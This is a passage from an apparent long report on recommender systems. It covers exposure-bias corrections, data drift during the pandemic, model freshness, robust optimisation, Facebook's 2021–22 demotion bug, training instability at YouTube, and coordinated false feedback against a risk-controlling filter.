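| Yahoo R3, 2025 | 0.682 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| KuaiRec, 2025 | 0.835 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| Coat, 2026 | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.684 |
| Yahoo R3, 2026 | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| KuaiRand, 2026 | 0.562 | 0.542 | 0.466 |

The gains are small at best, and on KuaiRand the doubly robust method did worse than chance. The choice of metric may explain part of the contrast with the 2016 results. People mostly rate songs they like, so an uncorrected model predicts ratings that are too high. Lowering every prediction by one star would greatly reduce the squared error but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

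Small propensities may explain the poor results on KuaiRand. The ordinary data cover about 8% of possible user-item pairs in Coat, 2% in Yahoo R3 and 0.7% in the part of KuaiRand used here. In the 2026 tests, the corrections helped only on Coat, which has the highest coverage. This pattern is consistent with the variance problem, but three datasets are too few to confirm it as the cause.

Training on some random data worked better. The *ConAlign* model, which links a network trained on the ordinary log to one trained on random exposures, reached 0.686 on Coat, 0.684 on Yahoo R3 and 0.637 on KuaiRand. Training pulls the second network towards the first only on examples that the first predicts better. Accuracy on ordinary Yahoo data fell from 0.657 to 0.629 without this link, but only to 0.654 with it. A platform needs accuracy on both random and ordinary data, because most of what it shows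 will still be personalised.

### Ordinary tests can pick the wrong model

Researchers can also use random or complete data to check whether ordinary offline tests identify good models. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) ranks about a hundred versions of standard recommenders twice, once with an ordinary log and once with much more complete feedback. It compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

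For films, the complete feedback came from 51 people who said how interested they were in films suggested by several algorithms. Models were ranked by how well they put films of great interest in their top ten. The best ordinary test's ranking had a τ of 0.29 with this one, which means it ordered about 65% of pairs of models correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

On KuaiRec, every version of the ordinary test had a negative τ, between −0.17 and −0.59, which means it disagreed with the reference ranking on more pairs of models than it agreed on. Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They treated the share of a video watched as a rating, which may have put some models at a disadvantage, and they could not split the data by date. KuaiRec's complete data also favour popular videos, so the reference ranking is itself biased.

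*KuaiRec* shows more directly how exposure can change a test result. Gao and colleagues hid part of their complete data and evaluated several recommenders on the rest. A method that always suggested the most popular videos did well when the visible data consisted mostly of popular videos, but did worse as they revealed more of the less popular ones.

### The price of showing random items

Kuaishou now permanently collects data on randomly shown videos. With a small fixed probability, the system inserts a video drawn at random from the candidate pool at a random position in a user's feed, without personalisation. *ConAlign* does not give this probability, and Gao and colleagues withheld theirs for commercial reasons. The users they kept in KuaiRand saw about 43 random videos each, or between two and three a day.

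Neither paper reports how much the random videos reduced viewing. If people watched an ordinary recommendation for 30 seconds and a random video for 10 (invented figures), replacing one video in 100 would reduce watch time by 0.67%, unless people made up for it by watching more videos. Kuaishou considers a 0.1% change in time spent in the app significant, so to keep the loss below that, it could replace only about one video in 670.

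The benefits are also small by ordinary standards. In Kuaishou's live test, the model trained partly on randomly shown videos raised a seven-day retention measure by 0.029% and the number of videos watched to the end by 0.277%, with no significant change in watch time. The test compared ranking models, so it does not show whether these gains justify collecting the random data.

Showing random items also gives users worse recommendations, and users in the KuaiRand experiment did not know they were part of a test. A truly random sample would include spam and harmful videos that a ranking system would normally demote. Gao and colleagues removed advertisements and other spam before sampling, which protects users but leaves the data with no evidence about the removed videos. Their random set contained 7,583 videos, compared with 32 million in the same users' ordinary recommendations.

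Surveys avoid putting random items in the feed, but they yield much less data. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* notes that unbiased ratings are expensive and scarce, and describes methods that use a few of them to correct the propensities and guesses learned from a large biased log.

### What no log can reveal

All of these corrections require every reaction to have some chance of entering the data. If the ninety non-fans never saw the film, their propensity would be 0 and the log would contain only nine ratings of 5. The log would be the same even if those ninety people would have loved the film, so no weighting can distinguish the two cases.

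Showing items at random removes exposure bias for the items in the sample, but what people click or watch is still only a proxy for what they value.

Users' reactions to single items are also weak evidence of how they would respond to a whole feed. Parajuli and colleagues point out that even complete offline data may miss the effects of the interface, feedback loops and long-term satisfaction. For example, KuaiRec data cannot be used to determine how its 1,411 users would have reacted to the same videos after a year with a different feed.

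## Changing behaviour and outdated models: Facebook, ByteDance and the pandemic

Even a complete and unbiased record of people's reactions describes only the period when the platform collected it. Their behaviour may later change, sometimes because of the feed itself but often because of outside causes such as a season, an election or a pandemic. A model trained on accurate data from last month can therefore make wrong predictions today.

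### Changes in users, items and reactions

The chance that a particular click appears in the log is the product of three factors:

P(user, item, click) = P(user) · P(item | user) · P(click | user, item)

Each factor can change while the others stay the same. The probabilities in the following examples are invented.

The mix of users can change. According to *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023), mostly tech-savvy city dwellers ordered groceries online before the pandemic, and then a much broader part of the population joined them. Suppose the original customers click on a ready meal 20% of the time and everyone else 5% of the time. If the original customers are 90% of users, the average is 18.5%. If their share falls to 50%, the average drops to 12.5%, although nobody's tastes have changed. A model that still predicts the old average for every user then overestimates clicks by almost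 half, while one that distinguishes the two groups stays accurate.

The available items can change too. Suppose readers of a news site open 5% of the articles they see. Then a new virus appears, and 40% of the articles are about it. Readers open 15% of those and still 5% of the rest, so the true average rises to 9%. A model trained without any articles on the topic may still predict 5% for every article, and so rank the virus stories no higher than the rest.

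Finally, the same people can react differently to the same item. A customer might buy yoga pants 3% of the time when a shop suggests them in February, but 9% of the time in April, after starting to work from home. If the model's inputs about the customer and the product haven't changed, the model will still predict 3% until it is trained on new purchases.

*Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) uses "data drift" for a change in the distribution of records and "concept drift" for a change in the relationship the model has to learn. The first two examples are data drift, and the yoga pants example is concept drift.

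### How quickly models go out of date

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reported that handling data freshness as well as possible improved predictions only slightly. Adding one informative feature or choosing the right type of model helped much more. For example, combining two types of model beat either one alone by over 3%.

Eight years later, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, gave freshness much more weight. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender that learns continuously from incoming reactions. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each user and item, and a shared network combines these lists into predictions. Only a small fraction of the lists change in any short period, so the system copies just the changed ones to the live service about once a minute. The shared network changes slowly, so copying it once a day is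 enough.

The team used seven days of public ad-click data to measure the effect of the update interval. They trained a model on the first five days, then replayed the last two in order and updated the model at different intervals.

| Update interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.7966 | 0.7942 |
| 1 hour | 0.7978 | 0.7944 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7980 | 0.7943 |

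Updating every five hours achieved about two thirds of the total gain, and going from one hour to 30 minutes added almost nothing. But in a live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, continuous training raised AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. The paper doesn't explain why this gain was so much larger.

*Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used production data from ByteDance to compare a model that received no updates with one updated every ten minutes. Over one hour, the AUC of the model without updates was on average 1.29% lower. More than 10% of the numbers describing users and items changed within ten minutes. Copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte model to the live machines takes over 26 minutes on a typical data-centre network, so hardware limits how up to date a very large model can be. The team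 instead trained a small correction on the live machines, which raised AUC by 0.12% compared with ten-minute updates.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Yu and colleagues used the same public data as *Monolith* and found a loss of 2.24% without updates in a one-hour test. The table above implies a loss of less than 0.5%, even though that test covered two days.

Different parts of a system can also age differently. The Russian search company Yandex computes a summary of each user's long history in advance, because doing so while the user waits would take too long. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) reports how much of the resulting gain in prediction remains when parts of the system are old. A five-day-old summary reduced the gain by 0.38 percentage points, and a six-month-old model reduced it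 by 3.40. For comparison, the version Yandex adopted had improved predictions for search ads by 11.7 points.

The researchers conclude that regular retraining matters much more than fresh summaries. But they compared summaries that were five days old with a model that was six months old, and performance fell more per day of age with the summaries. As a useful precaution, they train the model on summaries that leave out the user's last two days, so it learns to work with the delay that will occur in use.

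Daily retraining is now common practice. Like LinkedIn, the streaming service Tubi retrains its model every day, according to *TubiFM* (2026).

### Random and time-ordered tests

Many offline tests miss this problem because researchers set aside a random part of the log for testing. Suppose a feed shows the same number of posts about a topic each day, and people click on 2% of them for four days and 20% on the fifth, after a news event. A random split puts most of every day's data into training. The model learns the overall average of 5.6%, and its prediction looks perfect because the test data have the same average.

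In a time-ordered split, the model trains on the first four days and is tested on the fifth. It predicts 2% when the true rate is 20%. A live recommender is in the same position, since it has to predict what people will do next from past data alone.

Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, compared random and time-ordered splits on 40 million ad impressions from ten days in October 2014. When the training data ended on a Saturday and the test was on the Sunday, the random split gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than the time-ordered one. When both periods moved one day later, the difference was less than 0.001. Part of the first gap may have come from the random split's larger training set. Random splits can therefore make a model look better than it is, but one cut-off date is not enough to measure by how much.

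Random splits also understated calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual click rates. This error matters for any ranking score that multiplies probabilities by weights, as X's does. In the Sunday test, the simplest of three models had only 55–62% as much calibration error on the random split as on the next day's data. Over the four days after training, the error did not grow steadily for any of the models, so a model's age is a poor guide to its calibration over such short periods.

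Time-ordered tests can reveal only changes that are in the log, so no split of 2019 data would have shown how a model would perform in March 2020.

### The spring of 2020

At the end of February 2020, products related to Covid-19 took less than a week to fill the top ten Amazon searches in several countries, according to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*. Searches for these products peaked first in Italy, followed by Spain, France, Canada and the United States.

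The grocery delivery service Instacart uses a model to predict whether the person collecting an order will find a given product on the shelf. The app uses these predictions to decide which products to show and when to suggest a replacement. Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the model's accuracy, by the company's own measure, fell from 93% to 61% after customers began to stockpile in mid-March.

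Instacart's engineers responded by training the model on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks. They also recalculated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and adjusted the model's settings. By June, accuracy had recovered to about 85%. The report gives no separate figure for each change, and shopping may have become more predictable in the meantime.

In a later account, Instacart explains that its models adapt slowly because they need many observations, so the company also changes the minimum predicted availability a product needs to be shown in the app. Suppose this threshold is 70%, and the model still predicts 80% for eggs when the true figure has fallen to 50%. Raising the threshold to 85% hides the eggs immediately, without retraining. It also hides other products that are still on the shelves, so Instacart sets different thresholds for different retailers,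 locations and categories.

Sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar items at the clothing company Stitch Fix rose by 350% in one quarter (Pressman, 2020, *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*). The company's algorithm recommends clothes to human stylists, who decide what to send. The stylists knew why customers' needs had changed and could compensate for outdated recommendations. The company did not say how inaccurate the recommendations were.

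Retraining was not always possible. One practitioner interviewed for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* recalled that the team knew the data had changed but had to wait because there was too little new data to train on. New data could also be misleading, because sales of a product fall to zero when it runs out, however many people want it. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* notes that shortages made this problem worse.

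### The risks of learning too quickly

Data from an Austrian newspaper in the same period show what a recommender can learn from a sudden change. *The Role of Bias in News Recommendation* (Kolb, Nalis and colleagues, 2022) studied the website of Der Standard. In one week of November 2019, articles related to the coronavirus received 127 of 13.7 million clicks. In a week of March 2020, they received nearly all of that week's clicks.

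The researchers trained the same kind of recommender separately on each week's data. The reader's next article was among its top ten suggestions 28% of the time in November and 37% in March, probably because readers had concentrated on fewer articles and so were easier to predict. But the recommended articles also became more similar, with the overlap between their keywords rising from 0.006 to 0.080 on a scale from 0 to 1. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this, as with the exposure collapse described earlier.

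Readers may well have wanted mostly news about the virus that week, and the newspaper was publishing a great deal of it. But the overlap had fallen to 0.017 by November 2020, so a model trained only on the March data would have learned a partly temporary interest.

The newest data are also incomplete. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* explains that a platform can add an ad to its training data as soon as it has shown the ad, but nobody has clicked on it yet. If 4% of people eventually click and half of them click more than an hour later, the data from the first hour will show a rate of 2%. Waiting for the late clicks gives the right rate but delays the update.

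Liu found a similar problem when correcting models' calibration with recent data. Corrections based on the last six hours made calibration worse in about a third of cases. Using 12 hours reduced the number of harmful corrections from 13–17 out of 36 to 3–5, but using 24 hours increased it again. A sample spread over 12 hours but no larger than one hour's data kept 88% of the benefit, so the amount of data was not the main reason for the improvement. Data from a few hours in the early morning, for instance, may be a poor guide to the afternoon.

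Fast learning also makes manipulation easier. Suppose a platform records 10,000 genuine reactions an hour and someone adds 1,000 false ones. The false reactions make up 9% of that hour's data but only 0.06% of a week's. They could change the rankings of a model trained mainly on the last hour, but would hardly affect those of a model trained on the whole week.

Some platforms therefore test each update before using it. *Trinity* (2026) describes a recommender for users with little history, whose behaviour varies so much that a day of noisy data can make the model worse. A new version replaces the old one only if its AUC is higher and its predicted click totals remain about as accurate. Such checks do not always work. Liu tested one that applied a correction only when recent calibration errors seemed large enough, but it brought no benefit when tested on a different period from the one used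 to design it.

Another precaution is to choose the new training data carefully. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a Spotify study, used ten years of listening data from about 10,000 users. The researchers updated a model every six months with only 20% of the new data and measured how much of the accuracy lost through ageing it regained, compared with using all the data. After one year, a randomly chosen 20% had recovered 38% of the loss. Choosing listening histories that resembled those of the latest month, while avoiding near-duplicates, recovered 72%. In a simpler version of the method, a mixture of the most and least similar histories worked better than only the most similar ones.

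### Training for the worst case

A platform can also prepare for change in advance. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, or prediction error, over the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst expected loss over every distribution within a set distance of the training data:

minimise over θ: max E_Q[loss(θ)], over all Q with distance(Q, P) ≤ ρ

Here θ is the model's parameters, P is the distribution of the training data, Q is a distribution the model might be used on later, and ρ is how large a change the designer wants the model to withstand. If ρ is 0, this is ordinary training.

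For example, suppose a shop has to decide which of two products to put first for new visitors about whom it knows nothing. Visitors click only on the first product, and they belong to two groups with these click rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine first | 30% | 5% |
| Rice cooker first | 22% | 20% |

Group A makes up 80% of visitors in the training data. The distance between two distributions is the number of percentage points by which the share of group B differs. The average click rates are then:

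| Share of group B | Coffee machine first | Rice cooker first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (as in training) | 25.0% | 21.6% |
| 30% | 22.5% | 21.4% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 21.0% |

Ordinary training puts the coffee machine first. Robust training does the same when ρ is 10 points, because group B's share can then be at most 30%, and the coffee machine still does better at that share. When ρ is 30 points, both rankings do worst when group B's share is 50%. The rice cooker does better at that share, so robust training puts it first.

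This protection loses 3.4 clicks per 100 visitors if nothing changes, or about 14% of all clicks, and gains 3.5 per 100 if group B's share rises to 50%. If those were the only two possibilities, the change would need to have at least a 49% chance of happening for the rice cooker to get more clicks on average. Someone who cares only about average clicks should therefore choose the robust ranking only if a large change is quite likely. The case for it is stronger if failing group B does serious harm, for example because its members depend on the service for food.

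If the shop could tell the groups apart, it could avoid the conflict by showing each group its preferred product. This would get 28 clicks per 100 visitors with the original mix and 25 with an even mix. Whatever group B's share, it would get at least as many clicks as either fixed ranking.

In *Efficient and Responsible Adaptation of Large Language Models for Robust Top-k Recommendations*, Kaur and Shah (2024) explain that training on average loss can serve some groups badly, and that people who rate few items get worse recommendations on average. They mention S-DRO, a version of distributionally robust optimisation for continuously arriving data, which aims to improve results across groups of users, particularly by accommodating their different tastes for popular items. They also note that reordering recommendations to narrow the gap between groups can make results worse for well-served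 users or reduce overall quality.

Kaur and Shah treat poorly served users separately. Their system finds people with few ratings and poor recommendations, uses a language model to rank items for them, and keeps that ranking if it is better than the original. On three datasets, this improved robustness across groups by about 12%. A live platform would have to choose between the two rankings before the user reacted, so its gain could be smaller.

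Worst-case training is more stable than fast retraining because a brief trend or a burst of false reactions does not change the model until someone trains it again. But it gives up some performance every day to guard against a change that may never come. It also protects only against the kinds of change its designer included. In the example, ρ covers the mix of visitors, so the method does not help if group A loses interest in coffee. Many versions can only reweight cases already in the training data, and data from before 2020 included almost no examples of people shopping during a pandemic.

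A platform can combine the two methods, because frequent retraining reduces how much change a model has to withstand. If group B's share rises by one point a day and the shop retrains daily, it can set ρ to one point. It would then keep the coffee machine first until group B reached roughly a third of visitors, then switch to the rice cooker. A shop that retrained once a month would have to allow for 30 points and would put the rice cooker first from the start. Daily retraining avoids most of the loss from switching too early when change is gradual, but it would not have helped Instacart much in the first days of stockpiling.

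## Facebook's ranking failure of 2021 and 2022

Between October 2021 and March 2022, a software error caused Facebook's News Feed to repeatedly fail to demote posts that the company had marked as misleading or probably harmful. Such errors can make a recommender show people the wrong things even when its objective is sound and its training data is up to date. Choosing better engagement weights would not have prevented this failure.

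### How demotion works

Facebook demotes posts, meaning it lowers their ranking scores, if they come close to breaking its rules or if its software flags them as likely violations and nobody has reviewed them yet. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025), the strength of a demotion depends partly on how often the account has broken the rules before and on the confidence of the system's prediction.

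In the simplest version, the platform multiplies the score by a number below 1. In this invented example, fact-checkers have rated the first post false:

| Post | Original score | Multiplier | Final score | Final score if the multiplier is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False story | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Holiday photographs | 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Local news | 55 | 1 | 55 | 55 |

With the demotion, the false story comes third. If a program fails to read the multiplier and continues without it, the story comes first. Nothing crashes, and 100 is an ordinary score, so the feed does not look broken.

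A bug that stops posts from being demoted can improve the usual metrics. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer a post comes to breaking the rules, the more people engage with it, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. The bug might therefore look like an improvement in an A/B test that measured only engagement.

### What the internal report described

The main public source is The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022), which draws on an internal report circulated at the company that March. The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect at first. In October 2021, engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Accounts that Facebook had designated repeat misinformation offenders were getting up to 30% more views worldwide.

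The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022, about five months after they first noticed the problem. During this period the system also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, which Facebook had promised to stop recommending after Russia invaded Ukraine. The company classed the incident as a level-one "site event", second in severity only to level zero.

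The published accounts do not explain why the search took so long, but the timing suggests some possible reasons. Engineers usually look first at what changed just before a problem began, and this fault was already two years old. Something else must have triggered it in October, and because the surges came and went, an engineer who reversed a recent change could easily have thought the problem was fixed when it had only paused. Facebook was also changing what it demoted. Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025) lists new demotions in December 2021 for incitement to violence, bullying and spam from public groups.

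Such faults are hard to trace in any large ranking system. Meta (2024) explains that a bad prediction in its advertising models can start several systems upstream, and that a small loss of quality looks much like an ordinary change in traffic. The company's engineers make thousands of changes a day to the ads system alone, according to @Scale (2023).

### Meta's account and the size of the effect

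Meta confirmed that a software bug had caused the problem. Its spokesperson Joe Osborne said the company had detected inconsistent demotion five times, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". The bug did not affect the removal of posts that clearly broke the rules. In a statement to Protocol, quoted in *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), Meta said The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug. It argued that few views were affected because most posts are never eligible for demotion, and that fact-checking labels and other demotions had stayed in place.

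The internal report, however, said that as much as half of all News Feed views had been exposed to potential "integrity risks". The two descriptions are compatible because this figure covers all the views that the fault could have affected. Only a small share of those views may have been of posts that the ranking process should have demoted.

A very small share of views can still be a large number. Suppose, with invented figures, that the feed shows 100 billion posts a day and 0.1% of those views, or 100 million, are of posts the system has demoted. A 30% increase in views of demoted posts would add 30 million views a day, which is only 0.03% of all views.

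The 30% rise is also weak evidence of how completely demotion failed. If demotion normally halves a post's views, losing it altogether would double them, so a 30% rise would fit a demotion that failed about three times in ten. The same rise would fit a demotion that failed every time if it normally removes only 23% of a post's views. Facebook had not published how much a demotion reduces views, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to what happened.

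Both sides agree that there was a bug, that demotion failed repeatedly and that engineers fixed it. Facebook also confirmed the 30% figure for repeat offenders to The Verge. The number of extra views is unknown. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, pointed out that Osborne gave no data for the claim that the impact was small. Protocol added that Meta had stopped giving new users access to CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track popular posts. Even a visible rise in violent content could have come from the war in Ukraine rather than the bug.

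### When training breaks down

Training can also produce a broken model even when the objective and the code are correct. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Tang, Sathiamoorthy and colleagues, 2023) describes how this kept happening to ranking models at YouTube.

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, or prediction error. A setting called the learning rate, η, controls the size of each step. In the simplest case there is one parameter, w, whose best value is 0, and the loss is ½αw², where α measures how sharply the loss curves. Each step then gives

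new w = (1 − ηα) · w

If α is 20 and η is 0.09, each step multiplies w by −0.8, so w overshoots its best value, 0, but gets closer to it. If η is 0.11, each step multiplies w by −1.2, and after 20 steps w is 38 times as far from 0 as when it started. Training is stable only when η is below 2/α, which is 0.1 here.

A recommender is especially prone to this because its data keep changing. It needs a high learning rate to keep up, and Tang and colleagues think that a sudden change in the data can increase the curvature of the loss. YouTube's ranking model also predicts several kinds of behaviour with shared layers, so a bad update from one prediction can make the others worse.

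In one training run, the model was working normally at step 198,700. By step 198,900, its AUC had fallen to 0.5, no better than random ranking. Its parameters had reached values at which further training barely changed them, so it could not recover. Smaller breakdowns sometimes corrected themselves before anyone could detect them, because checking the model often enough to catch them would have slowed training.

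The usual remedy is to shrink an update when its overall size is too large, but this can miss a drastic change to just a few parameters. Tang and colleagues' method, Clippy, checks every parameter. In their experiments, it allowed each one to change by at most

0.5 · |current value| + 0.01

A parameter of 0.2 can change by up to 0.11. If training proposes a change of 1.1, Clippy scales every change in that layer down to a tenth of its size. Training YouTube's test models always failed without a safeguard but succeeded with Clippy, even at twice the normal learning rate. On the most complex model, Clippy gave a slightly higher AUC than the best existing method (0.7237 versus 0.7227).

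Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Training Instability in Large-Scale Recommender Systems*, still found the problem in a short-video recommender at Google. They combined limits on updates, on the values passed between layers and on the influence of large errors. This reduced the measured loss by 65%, though partly because the new loss formula counts large errors less heavily. Their stress tests are better evidence, because at five times the normal learning rate the protected models finished training while the ordinary ones consistently broke down.

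### Accurate scores that become overconfident

A model's probabilities can also be accurate at first but wrong later in the pipeline. In Microsoft's search advertising system, a model estimates the chance that an ad is relevant to a search. Other software then filters the ads before an auction decides which ones appear. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that the average gap between predicted and actual relevance was under 2 percentage points before filtering and about 8 points afterwards, although the model had not changed.

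To see how this can happen, take 100 ads that all have a score of 0.6, of which 60 are relevant. The scores are correct. Now suppose a filter keeps 50 ads and favours high bidders, who in this invented case tend to have less relevant ads. If only 26 of the 50 are relevant, the true rate is 52%, but every score is still 0.6. For ads with the same score, the general rule is

average error after filtering = average error before filtering + Cov(error, survival) / share that survives

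where the error is actual relevance minus the score. Here it gives 0 + (−0.04)/0.5 = −0.08. The scores stay accurate only if survival is unrelated to relevance among ads with the same score.

The model's scores are already right across all the ads, so retraining it on all of them would not help. Somani and colleagues instead fitted a correction using only ads that had survived the filter. In a live test, the correction reduced the gap by 60% in one region and 71% in another. Users saw 3% to 9% fewer ads, mainly because irrelevant ones no longer passed the quality threshold. Revenue did not change significantly.

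Deliberate boosts can have a similar effect. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ranking model on Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, overestimated clicks by 4% for familiar kinds of video and by 15% for kinds the user had not seen recently. When the platform boosted the unfamiliar kinds to broaden people's interests, the overestimate grew to 24%, because the boost multiplied scores that were already too high.

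### One error in a million

Hoang's point that one error in a million still means thousands of mistakes a day applies to Taobao's recommender, which handles billions of requests daily. Facebook once reported that Instagram's Explore page made 90 million predictions a second, or about 7.8 trillion a day. An error rate of one in a million predictions, rather than requests, would mean about 7.8 million errors a day.

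Most of these would do little harm if scattered at random, since one bad prediction might move a single post a few places in one person's feed. A bug like Facebook's repeats the same error on the same kind of post for many people. In the invented example above, a feed that failed to apply any demotions would still handle 99.9% of views correctly. A low overall error rate is therefore poor evidence of safety when the errors fall on the most harmful posts.

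### Instagram in 2025 and YouTube in 2026

On 26 February 2025, Instagram users around the world found their Reels feeds full of videos of fights, injuries and deaths. Some had turned on the setting meant to filter such material, according to The Korea Times (2025). Meta apologised the next day and said it had fixed an error, but it gave no details of the cause, according to CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content*, and did not say how many people had seen the videos.

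CBS News later reported that a student who ran more than 40 accounts devoted to graphic violence saw months-old posts suddenly go viral. This suggests that the ranking or filtering had changed, not that there was a sudden wave of new uploads. The student estimated that the accounts gained 200,000 followers that day. As in the experiment on X, the effects of such a fault can outlast it, because people keep seeing posts from accounts they have followed.

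The investigation also found that graphic videos had reached people who did not want them both before and after that day, so the error worsened an existing problem. Instagram still suggested more than 300 accounts with posts it had flagged as sensitive.

On 17 February 2026, a fault in YouTube's recommendation system stopped videos from appearing on the home page and in several apps. Reuters' *YouTube restores service after brief streaming disruption* (2026) reports more than 320,000 user complaints in the United States at the peak, and TechRadar's *YouTube was down* (2026) gives a duration of around 90 minutes. An empty page is easier to notice than a feed that loads normally but shows the wrong posts, which helps explain why Facebook's fault lasted months.

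### Defences

An alarm on views of flagged posts would detect lost demotions whatever their cause. Facebook's engineers evidently had a measure like this, since they noticed the surge in October 2021, but it did not lead them to the bug. A more direct check would compare each post's score before and after the demotion step. If a post with a multiplier of 0.5 scores 100 before the step and still scores 100 afterward, the check can identify both the post and the step that failed. This could have caught the fault the first time it affected a real post.

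Checks on the models themselves would probably have missed this failure. Meta (2025) describes how Instagram, which runs over 1,000 models, used to overlook quality problems because its teams had no common way to measure them. Instagram now raises an alert when a model's predicted click rates drift too far from the actual ones, or when the model gets worse at telling clicks from non-clicks. In its ads system, Meta tests every new version of a model on held-back data before using it. These alerts and tests would catch a model that had broken down like YouTube's, but a later step can lose the demotion even when the model predicts clicks perfectly.

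Staged release, in which a change goes to a small share of users first, would not have caught Facebook's bug in 2019, when it had no visible effect. It might have caught whatever triggered the bug in 2021, if the trigger was a software change and engineers were tracking views of flagged posts. Suppose a test group normally views flagged posts 1,000 times a day. If the views are independent, that count typically varies by about 32 by chance, so a rise to 1,300 would stand out, even though total engagement would barely change. The Reels error was sudden and extreme, so a small test should have exposed it if a software release was the cause.

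A fallback is a simpler ranking that the platform can switch to while engineers look for a fault. When an experimental model fails at Instagram, engineers can send its traffic back to the main model, but they cannot just turn off the main model. FOX 13 News' *Is YouTube, YouTubeTV down?* (2026) reports that some people could still watch videos through their subscriptions during YouTube's outage. A chronological feed might have been a poor choice for Facebook because it showed people more untrustworthy content than the normal ranking did in the 2020 election experiment. A fallback that left out flagged posts would have suited this fault better, provided it did not rely on the same faulty code.

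Platforms can also limit the damage any one component can do. If a post's current multiplier is missing, the system could use the last one stored for that post. A default of 0.5 for every post would still rank the false story above the photographs, with scores of 50 and 30. A separate final check could cap flagged posts at, say, one in every 200 posts a person sees, however high their scores. This cap would have limited the harm from October onwards, even while the cause was unknown.

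A similar check might have stopped many of the Reels videos, since some carried Instagram's own "sensitive content" label when they appeared. It would have missed others, because neither an alarm nor a cap works on posts that nobody has flagged. CBS News found accounts on which Instagram had labelled one violent clip but not a nearly identical one beside it.

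## Coordinated false feedback, and voting rules that limit it

People can mislead a recommender on purpose by reacting to items in ways that do not reflect what they want. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a small group does this with the "Not Interested" button.

### A filter that depends on honest clicks

In 2025 De Toni and several co-authors proposed the risk-controlling recommender, which promises to keep unwanted items below a rate chosen by the platform. It adds a filter to an ordinary ranker:

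1. A model estimates each item's risk for each user, meaning the probability that the user would press "Not Interested".
2. The filter removes items whose risk is above a threshold.
3. The ranker chooses from the rest. If too few remain, the system fills the gaps with items the user has already watched and did not flag.

The platform sets the threshold using calibration data, a set of past reactions that it kept out of training. Let Q be the number of users in these data, R̂ the average share of their recommendations that they flagged, and α the highest acceptable rate. The system picks the least strict threshold for which

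Q/(Q + 1) · R̂ + 1/(Q + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for the possibility that the next user flags everything. With 999 users and a limit of 2%, R̂ must be at most about 1.9%. If future users resemble those in the calibration data, this keeps the expected rate of flagged items within 2%, however good the ranker is.

The guarantee covers clicks on a button, so it controls unwanted content only if people press the button honestly. Suppose ten of the 999 users flag everything they see. The limit allows flags equivalent to 19 complete lists, and these ten users take up ten of them. The other 989 users have to share the remaining nine, which cuts their permitted rate from 1.9% to 0.9%. De Toni and colleagues prove the general version:

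expected rate for honest users ≤ α − K/(Q + 1) · r

Here K is the number of coordinated users and r is the share of their recommendations that they flag. If the right-hand side is negative, the limit is zero. False flags therefore never violate the guarantee, but they make the filter stricter than the platform intended, which worsens recommendations for honest users.

### What a small group can do

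The researchers tested this on KuaiRand, which they believe is the only public dataset with real "Not Interested" clicks. Its users flagged about 0.002% of videos. If 1% of users instead flagged a tenth of what they saw, they would produce about 50 times as many flags as everyone else combined.

The simulated groups were 0.1% to 1% of the calibration users, or roughly four to 40 people. De Toni and colleagues measured the quality of everyone else's recommendations with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the items a user likes are nearer the top. In the worst case, a group of 40 lowered this score by 20%, which seems to mean 0.2 points under the study's formula. The filter also removed so many new videos that, in the most extreme test, up to 80% of recommendations were videos the user had already seen.

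These worst cases assume that the group knows the platform's internal risk estimates. Groups that used only public information did much less damage. When about eight users flagged a tenth of their videos, nDCG fell by about 10% in the worst case but only 2% with public information. Groups with only public information had little effect when they flagged fewer than 1% of their videos.

The groups also failed to hide a chosen category of video. Concentrating flags on one category reduced its exposure no more than flagging the same number of videos at random, because the threshold depends on the number of flags, not on which videos receive them. But the researchers recalculated only the threshold. A live platform might also train its ranker on the flags, which could make a targeted campaign more effective.

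### A separate threshold for each user

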